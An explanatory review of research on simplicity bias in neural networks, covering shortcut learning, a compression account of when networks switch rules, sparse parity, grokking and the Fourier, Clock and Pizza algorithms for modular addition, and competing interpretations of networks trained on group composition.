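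One dataset had a single linear cue and 49 more complex, five-interval cues, each enough on its own to predict every label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all fitted the data using only the linear cue. Shuffling that cue reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together left their predictions unchanged and hardly moved the raw scores behind them. A wide network still used only the linear cue when there were 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the linear cue and kept the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

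The researchers also joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers scored 100% by using the digits alone, and randomising the photographs did not change their accuracy. One of the four, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

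Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear cue, a three-interval cue and d − 2 noise inputs. After training, the weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the three-interval cue by a factor of roughly √d. A likely reason is that gradient descent follows the strongest signal, and the three-interval cue gives almost none at first because one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, which makes the two class averages coincide. A linear signal can't be the whole explanation, because in another dataset the networks used a five-interval cue but not the seven-interval ones, and neither kind has a linear signal if the intervals are symmetrical.

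A "cue" is easy to define for joined images but hard to define in general. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

Shuffling a cue tests only whether the network's output depends on it. A network whose output does not depend on the photograph may still represent something about it internally, as the last-layer retraining by Vasudeva and colleagues suggests.

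Relying on one cue makes a network fragile, because an attacker can fool it by changing that cue alone. To fool a classifier that averaged the evidence from all 50 numbers, the attacker would have to change many of them. Shah and colleagues computed small fixed changes that ruined a network's accuracy when added to any input. For one image classifier, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit. On the artificial data, the three kinds of network had essentially the same weak point, so an attack designed for one also worked on the others. The networks also stayed confident when the complex cues contradicted the simple one, so their confidence could not be used to detect errors. Averaging several networks and training on attacked examples helped somewhat, but the networks still didn't use the complex cues.

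Accuracy on ordinary test data can suffer too. In one dataset, the linear cue carried no information for 10% of the examples, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time, while the seven-interval cues were always right. Networks trained on this data had a training accuracy above 98%, more than the linear cue allows, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the linear rule got wrong. They scored 94% to 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear cue. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100%.

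### Paying for a rule and for its errors

These networks kept a rule with 5% errors when rules with none were available. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will give up a simple rule for a more accurate one. With the inputs already known, the expected description length of the labels of N examples is

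total bits = L + N × c

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule and c is the average number of bits needed to encode a label once the rule is known. If a rule errs on a share e of the examples, and its stated confidence matches that error rate, then c is the entropy of its errors, −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Marty and colleagues propose that a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total.

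In a made-up example, a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and is wrong 10% of the time, so encoding its errors takes 0.469 bits per example. A better rule takes 1,000 bits to state and is wrong 1% of the time, so encoding its errors takes 0.081 bits per example.

| Training examples | Shortcut: total bits | Better rule: total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 | 1,081 |
| 2,450 | 1,199 | 1,198 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | 1,808 |

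The better rule takes 950 more bits to state but needs 0.388 fewer bits for each example, so it gives the shorter total description after 950 / 0.388, or about 2,450, examples. The switch takes more data when the shortcut is more reliable, and would come at about 4,600 examples if the shortcut made only 5% errors.

This account fits the results of Shah and colleagues well. When the simple and complex cues are equally accurate, the complex one saves nothing per example, so no amount of data should make a network switch. In the dataset with the imperfect linear cue, the seven-interval cues on their own save a whole bit per label compared with guessing. Next to the linear cue they save only about 0.1 bits, because the linear cue leaves only 10% of the labels undecided. They would need about ten times as much data to offset their extra complexity. A training set can be large enough for a network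 to learn a complex cue when it is the only one available, but far too small for the network to prefer it when the linear cue is also present. If this account is right, networks trained on this dataset should have switched to the complex cues with enough extra examples.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues estimated L for each rule. They trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only one cue was informative. After each stage, they measured how many bits were needed to encode the next batch's labels with the network. To estimate L, they added up the bits above the final level across all the batches. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

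That comes close to the circular definition of simplicity as whatever networks learn easily. But the prediction can still fail, because the researchers measure each cue on its own and then predict which one a network will use when the cues compete, and at what dataset size.

In their benchmark, a network must decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In the first scenario, the digit's shape always determines the correct label, while its colour matches the label in 75% of the images. The account predicts that a network will use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has many. The less reliable the colour, the fewer examples the network should need before it switches to shape.

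In the second scenario, the extra data does harm. The images come from two equally common sources with opposite colour codes, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be at most 85% accurate. A watermark in the last column of pixels identifies the source, and source and colour together determine the label exactly. But using the watermark requires memorising 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each source. As the training set grew, networks first came to rely on shape, then switched to the watermark and colour. The watermark rule is more accurate on images from these two sources, but it may fail on images from a new one.

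In the illustrative example, this would be a third rule that takes 10,000 bits to state and is wrong on 0.1% of examples. It starts to give the shortest total description at about 130,000 examples. If only the 1,000-bit rule works under new conditions, a network trained on between about 2,450 and 130,000 examples works under those conditions. Training on more varied sources can reduce the lower end of this range, because it makes the shortcut less accurate.

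Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying the noise and the number of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and used both cues near the switching point, while the theory considers only rules that use a single cue. The experiments used small fully connected networks and 32 × 32 images because estimating L requires training a new network for every sample size. This is good evidence that the trade-off governs this kind of task, but nobody has shown that it predicts switching points in large models.

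### Sparse parity and noisy inputs

Researchers can compute the best possible predictor for Boolean functions and compare a network with it. A sparse Boolean function depends on only a few of its input bits. To learn the parity of 4 bits out of 20, for example, a network has to find the right 4 bits among 4,845 possible sets.

Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) found that transformers and LSTMs both learn functions of low sensitivity first. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that transformers cope well with wrong labels, and that LSTMs generally fail on sparse parities of more than 20 bits even when the data are clean.

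Peters and colleagues add noise to the inputs instead. They compute each label from a clean string of bits, then flip each bit with probability p before giving the string to the network. After training, they test the network on clean strings.

This kind of noise can make a simpler function the better predictor. Take the AND of two bits with p = 0.3. When the network receives 11, the chance that the original string was also 11 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 0 is the better guess. It is an even better guess for the other three strings. Always answering 0 is wrong 25% of the time on both noisy and clean data, while AND is wrong 25.5% of the time on noisy data and never wrong on clean data.

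Parity does not have this problem, and neither does majority over an odd number of bits (the function that returns the more common bit), because for both, the function itself is also the best guess from noisy inputs. Transformers learned both well. On the majority of 5 bits out of 20, with 2,000 training examples and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

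Such functions are exceptional. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. Peters and colleagues prove that, for large n, the average sensitivity of the best guess from noisy inputs is about

(n/π) × arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This is 0.43n when p = 0.1 and 0.24n when p = 0.3. They also trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits. The transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data, with little overfitting, but they did well on clean data only when the true function and the best guess were almost the same.

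That result alone is weak evidence for simplicity bias. The simpler function usually also makes fewer errors on noisy data, so a learner that only minimised error would choose it too. The researchers therefore built a "trap", a function with a much less sensitive rival that is almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the rival, while LSTMs failed because they memorised the training examples. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

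Reversing the preference in this last step reversed the outcome, which makes the trap one of the better experiments in this literature. However, the extra term did not generally correct the failure in transformers when the simpler function was much more accurate on noisy data. Peters and colleagues note that the effect needs fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have.

### Transformers and plain networks on parity

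*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares small transformers with fully connected networks (MLPs) on parity over half of d input bits, with or without noise. Raising d makes the parity harder to find.

With 8,000 clean examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, both kinds of network reliably learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16 and generalised perfectly. They clearly learned a regular rule rather than memorising the examples, but low sensitivity does not explain this. Parity over 8 bits has a sensitivity of 8. A table that stores the training examples and answers 0 for every other string has a sensitivity of just under 2, because most strings get the same answer as most of their neighbours. A bias towards low sensitivity alone would favour the table. Parity has a much shorter description, however, since specifying 8 positions out of 16 takes about 14 bits, while the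 table needs thousands.

When Paren supplied ten times as many examples but kept the same 10,000 training steps, the MLP could learn parities up to d = 22, while the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy for d = 18, first with 10,000 steps and then with the number of steps in proportion to the data.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test accuracy | Scaled steps: training / test accuracy |
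|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it could not fit the training set, but with ten times as many steps it learned the parity perfectly. At 8,000 examples, both columns use the same number of steps, so the gap between them gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. Extra steps did not remove the slowdown entirely. For d = 22, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps.

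The advantage reversed when noise made some of the labels disagree with the parity. MLPs often overfitted, while transformers were more likely to find the rule. Transformers were less affected than MLPs by noise but more affected by the size of the parity, and larger datasets widened both differences.

Paren also tested competing parities. With two cues and at least 80,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer learned to use the better cue, as the compression account predicts. A harder test combined five weak cues, each right 60% of the time, with one strong cue that was always right. A majority vote of the weak cues would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most cases they failed to use the strong cue when it covered 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was impossible,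 the MLP improved but the transformer often did worse.

Paren attributes this to the transformer's strong simplicity bias. That may be partly right, but simplicity bias is a preference among functions that fit the data, and here the transformer often failed to fit the data at all, which points to the separate problem of slow optimisation. Paren suggests that attention has to identify the relevant bits from noisy gradients, and that more varied data make those gradients noisier, but did not test this. The two architectures are also hard to compare directly, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP and used different regularisation and a different learning rate.

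### Learning a different bias

If the usual simplicity bias is too strong for some tasks, changing it should improve accuracy on them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning a new activation function for each dataset. They chose activation functions because *Neural Redshift* had found that these strongly affect the complexity of random networks.

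Their activation function is a line drawn through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network while the activation stays fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce the error on held-out examples, and the process repeats with new random weights. The procedure optimises accuracy, and the researchers measure complexity only afterwards, by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

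On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activations brought little or no gain. Starting from ReLU, the procedure found a smooth variant very similar to the already common GeLU. Starting from zero, it found wave-like functions that did about as well. This fits the idea that engineers kept the components that worked on real data.

The result changed when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, for example outputting 7 for a picture of a seven. ReLU networks did much worse on this version, and learned activations clearly helped. More complex learned functions were also more accurate, unlike in ordinary classification. The images and their classes were the same in both versions, so the way a designer poses a problem can affect whether the usual bias suits it.

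Teney and colleagues also used 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, where neural networks often do worse than decision trees. In this kind of data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Networks with learned activations closed the gap with trees on average. Those with a separate activation for each column did best and produced the sharp boundaries typical of trees. The best level of complexity varied, and ReLU networks already did quite well on some datasets.

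To test for shortcuts, they used a version of the joined images in which a digit and a photograph both indicated one of ten classes. Networks with ReLU relied on the digit, and their accuracy on the photograph alone was no better than chance. Replacing ReLU with an activation function learned for this task shifted the networks towards the photograph, but the researchers had to specify the cue they wanted by supplying held-out examples in which only the photograph was informative. Even with the learned activation, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit after enough training.

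The gains were largest on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU and 61.5% with a single activation function learned across all the tasks. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation also made training about ten times faster and essentially eliminated grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples.

These experiments used small fully connected networks, so they do not show that large models would benefit. The activations also changed more than complexity, since networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same complexity on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

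### When the bias helps and when it hurts

A preference for simple rules helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data. This is true of the 16-bit parity and seems to be true of image classification. The preference is especially useful when labels are noisy or examples are scarce, because memorising is then the main alternative.

Simplicity bias produces shortcuts when a simpler cue is almost as accurate as the intended rule on the training data. More examples of the same kind can fix this only if the intended rule makes fewer errors on that data than the shortcut does. If the two are equally accurate, as in the joined images, the remedy is to add examples in which they disagree. If the shortcut is more accurate, as with the watermarks, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

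The bias prevents a network from learning a complex target when a simpler function fits the available data about as well, as with noisy inputs. In such cases, low training error doesn't show that the network has learned the target. Changing the loss or the activation function can help, but only if the designer already knows that the target is complex. When a network can't fit even its training data, as with the larger parities, the first thing to try is longer training.

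## Evidence from networks trained on modular arithmetic

Researchers use tests with competing cues to study which function a network learns, but they have to examine the weights to find the algorithm the network uses to compute it. They have done this most thoroughly for networks that learn modular arithmetic, where the correct function can be written in one line and there are few enough inputs to test them all.

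### The task and the late jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder on division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, or about 59 for each training pair, so it has ample capacity to memorise them. It receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

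The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. This late jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. The network had fitted the training pairs long before the jump, so the need to fit them cannot explain why it moved from one function that fits them to another.

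### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p = 113. The circle takes care of the remainder, because going past p leads back to the start, as on a clock. With w = 2πk/p, the steps are:

1. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
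2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values together and add the angles by means of two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine these results into cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This step is only a weighted sum, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers.
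4. The network adds up the results for a few frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Leaving aside how heavily each frequency counts, the score for c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A small example with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 shows how the cosines cancel out for wrong answers. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer is 8 − 7 = 1.

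| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The network for p = 113 used only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher.

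### Checking the algorithm by removing parts

The researchers first noticed that the weights were periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, and found that the embedding had sizeable components at only six frequencies, five of which the later layers used. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency. The output weights used ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

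A pattern in the weights might still play no part in how the network gets its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss again, a method called ablation.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer's output | 0.00000012 |
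| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing everything else improved the network's performance, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. This is strong evidence that the network's answers come from these waves. The researchers found broadly similar results with other prime moduli, numbers of layers and fractions of the data used for training.

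### In which sense the algorithm is simple

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The Fourier algorithm computes the same function but takes much more code. The human method can be written as `(a+b)%113`, while the Fourier method needs cosines, a choice of frequencies and 113 scores for every sum. So the network did not find the simplest algorithm by the measure Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity.

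The comparison is less clear if simplicity means using fewer weights. The human method starts with quantities, but this network starts with unordered symbols and has to produce a separate score for each answer. To use the human method, it would have to learn an order for the symbols, test whether the total has reached 113, and turn the result back into a symbol. The Fourier method places the numbers on a circle, so it needs no test for wrap-around, and its last step is a weighted sum. It therefore seems well suited to the network, but this argument is informal because Nanda and colleagues did not build a network that uses the human method and count its weights.

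Both methods are far simpler than memorising. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, while specifying five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits, plus a short fixed program for the trigonometry. Grokking is therefore good evidence that training can replace a long table with a compact rule, but not that it finds the shortest one.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. At each stage they measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the scores, and again with those five removed. Removing them should ruin the Fourier algorithm but hardly affect memorised answers, which are spread over all frequencies.

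For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it increasingly relied on those frequencies, even for the training pairs, but its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat because the memorised answers were still interfering. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes the network lost what it had memorised, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only then. The network had therefore formed the new algorithm gradually before it suddenly removed the old one.

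Weight decay seems to drive this change. The sum of the squared weights fell while the Fourier circuit was forming and fell faster during the clean-up. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen in these networks without weight decay or another regulariser. Once the network fits the training pairs, there is little loss left to reduce, but weight decay still pushes the network towards solutions that fit them with smaller weights.

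According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while the generalising circuit does not. Their account also correctly predicted two new effects, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve that was already known. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late jump reaches only partial accuracy.

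Weight decay does not fully explain grokking, however. The same review reports that researchers can produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) examines other kinds of model and points out that neural networks can grok without explicit regularisation. It proposes a more general mechanism, in which training finds a complex solution first and a simple one later if complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not. The proposal assumes that the simplest solutions generalise best, which its authors consider justified for algorithmic tasks.

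Networks trained on modular addition memorise the training data before they learn a simpler solution, whereas networks usually learn simple functions first. These findings are compatible because the early simple functions do not fully fit the training data. In modular addition, a rough early rule is of little use, and the first solution that fits all the training data is a memorised one.

Tracking complexity through this process requires a better measure than the size of the weights, which can change while the function stays the same. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) builds on an earlier simulation of two liquids mixing, in which researchers compressed a coarse description of the liquids and measured its compressed size. This size rose and then fell, because the swirls that form during mixing are harder to describe than either the separated or the fully mixed liquids. The paper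 makes the idea precise with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how far data can be compressed if small errors are allowed, and uses the resulting measure to explain grokking. On this view, a network's complexity should rise as it memorises unrelated answers and fall when one rule replaces them.

Another measure, the linear mapping number, extends the idea of counting a ReLU network's linear regions to other activation functions. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) reports that this measure captures the compression that accompanies grokking in modular arithmetic and related tasks, but the weight norm does not.

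### Why waves give large margins

A result about margins helps explain why the network uses sines and cosines, which the preference for small weights does not explain by itself. The margin is the smallest amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the score of any wrong answer. Larger weights increase all of these differences, so margins should be compared at a fixed weight size. Finding the largest margin for a given weight size is much the same problem as finding the smallest weights that reach a required margin, which weight decay encourages.

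*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves a result for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the margin is largest when each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency and the neurons together cover every frequency.

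A simplified calculation shows why using every frequency helps. Suppose the score is a mixture of cosines whose shares add up to 1, so the correct answer always scores 1. For p = 113, its lead over the 112 wrong answers then averages 113/112, or about 1.01, whatever the mixture. The smallest lead can't exceed this average, and it equals the average when all 56 frequencies have equal shares, because all the leads are then the same. The five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues, with equal shares, give a smallest lead of 0.48, and a single frequency gives 0.0015. The example with p = 7 used all three available frequencies, which is why every wrong answer had the same score.

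The theorem makes the waves much less mysterious by showing that they follow from a preference unrelated to trigonometry. But it covers a simpler kind of network than the transformer, and it predicts that such a network will use all 56 frequencies, while the transformer used five.

### Clock and Pizza

The Fourier algorithm relies on multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, attention always gave both inputs the same weight, so it could not do this multiplication. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles. The standard one used the Fourier algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, and the other used a different algorithm, which it calls the Pizza.

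The Pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint is inside the circle, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The score for c is approximately

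|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the extra factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 for the three frequencies. The correct answer scores 1.75 instead of 3, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.22. The algorithm does worst when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Using several circles mostly solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

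Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b in a Pizza network, but should not in a Clock network. When they reduced the altered network's embedding to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The altered network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle left and 91.4% with three, while the standard transformer still scored 100% with three.

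"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied the strength of attention between the two versions. Transformers with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, possibly because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. All these networks were trained on the same task and learned the same function with perfect accuracy, so only the architecture affected which algorithm was easier to learn. Although the Pizza algorithm has a longer formula, it is simpler for a network that can easily compute absolute values but not products.

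Zhong and colleagues also found structure that neither algorithm needs. The altered network had three extra circles that work best for the pairs the main three handle badly. Alone, the extra circles gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the main three. The researchers conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to make up for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later reduced their role. If so, the learned algorithm still contains traces of how the network learned it.

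Many networks did not fit either account. Of the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their test for circles was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have relied mostly on circles, but the clean algorithms still describe a selected group of networks.

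### Three readings of the same network

Addition modulo 113 amounts to combining rotations of a circle. These rotations form a group, which is a system of reversible moves. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S₅, in which the order of the moves matters. Three teams studied small networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements, and they disagreed about how the networks combine them.

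*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the Fourier algorithm to other groups. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to making one move after the other. On the paper's reading, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The score for c is the trace of this product (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c matches the combined move. For turns of a circle, the matrices are 2 × 2 and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock score.

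In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other, called the sign, uses a single number, +1 or −1. The embedding could have used 120 independent directions but used 17, which equals the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for the sign. Removing the 4 × 4 matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

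Chughtai and colleagues also tested whether training favours simpler representations, meaning those with smaller matrices. In 50 training runs, they found only a tendency to do so. Networks nearly always learned the sign representation first, but they often learned 5 × 5 representations when a 4 × 4 one would have been enough. They also learned one 4 × 4 representation more often than another that performs better for the same weight norm. This counts against the view that training reliably finds the solution with the smallest weights.

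Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found neurons that check where one object ends up. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the single-number sign. Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements together carry the object in slot 1 to slot 5. The first must carry it to some middle slot, and the second must carry whatever is in that same slot to slot 5. Each possible middle slot has its own value, which is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives the value of the middle slot from one rearrangement and the negative of that value from the other, so the two cancel exactly when the middle slots agree. Together, the 25 combinations of a starting slot and a final slot identify all 120 rearrangements. The set of rearrangements that carry a given object to a given slot is one kind of coset,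 and the networks also used other kinds.

This reading led to unusual predictions. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative totals, so a single neuron misses some cases where the values don't cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, and when Stander and colleagues made this change to trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. Flipping the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer made no difference, but flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets can produce the correlation between scores and traces that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for matrix multiplication.

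Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues both missed part of the structure. The matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors. For the 4 × 4 representation of S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from such a set. This explains why the weights match a representation, as Chughtai's team found, and why the neurons take only a few distinct values, as Stander's team found.

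Wu and colleagues tested all three readings by turning each into a proof. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, calculates how far the correct answer leads in the copy, and then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should allow such a proof with less computation than trying every input. For S₅, their own explanation gave a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They got no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

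This is the strictest of the three tests because an explanation that leaves out part of the computation produces a weak guarantee. More than half of the networks still did not reach the 95% guarantee. Their true accuracy may well have been higher, but the explanation was not complete or precise enough to prove it.

### Attempts to find one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues (2025) try to find one description that fits most of these findings. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network could use this to add modulo 91, but not modulo 113, which is prime.

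McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active when the answer lies within a stretch of that frequency's circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so only one answer lies within the stretches from several circles at once. Relabeling the numbers so that each neuron's frequency becomes 1 makes the inputs to neurons in Clock, Pizza and fully connected networks look alike. The account also fits the coset neurons of Stander and colleagues, since an exact coset is a special case of such a stretch.

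It also explains why networks use so few frequencies. By their theorem, when p = 113, six frequencies drawn at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every wrong one. For a modulus a thousand times larger, eleven frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 1.1. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used all the frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts, but adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduced the number. A few frequencies give a smaller margin than all of them, but evidently a large enough one.

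The unified account is broad because it leaves out detail. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that two programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm in this sense, but Clock multiplies while Pizza averages, and they fail on different inputs when Zhong and colleagues remove circles. Whether the networks learn "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail a description has to include. The theory also assumes that neurons follow single waves. McCracken and colleagues report that this holds across their networks, but it is less clear how it applies to the lines and curves that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

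*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) theoretically analyses the patterns that networks learn on finite groups in general. It uses a version of the Fourier transform in which representations replace frequencies and a block of numbers replaces each wave's single coefficient. This can help explain why training leads to representations at all. It would not by itself settle the dispute about S₅, because Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. both found weights concentrated on a few representations but disagreed about what the neurons compute with them.

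## Evidence from small networks set beside a simpler known solution

Nanda and colleagues could not check whether training had missed a simpler solution, because they had no network that adds the way a person does. The check requires a second network that does the same task in a simpler way, built by hand or found some other way. If this network is no larger than the trained one and works at least as well, training has missed a simpler solution. The comparison is much weaker evidence if the second network needs more neurons.

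### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for ways to predict what neural networks will do, published a collection of very small trained networks in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for researchers who hope to understand a network completely. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 3, 1, 5, 4, the answer is the fourth position.

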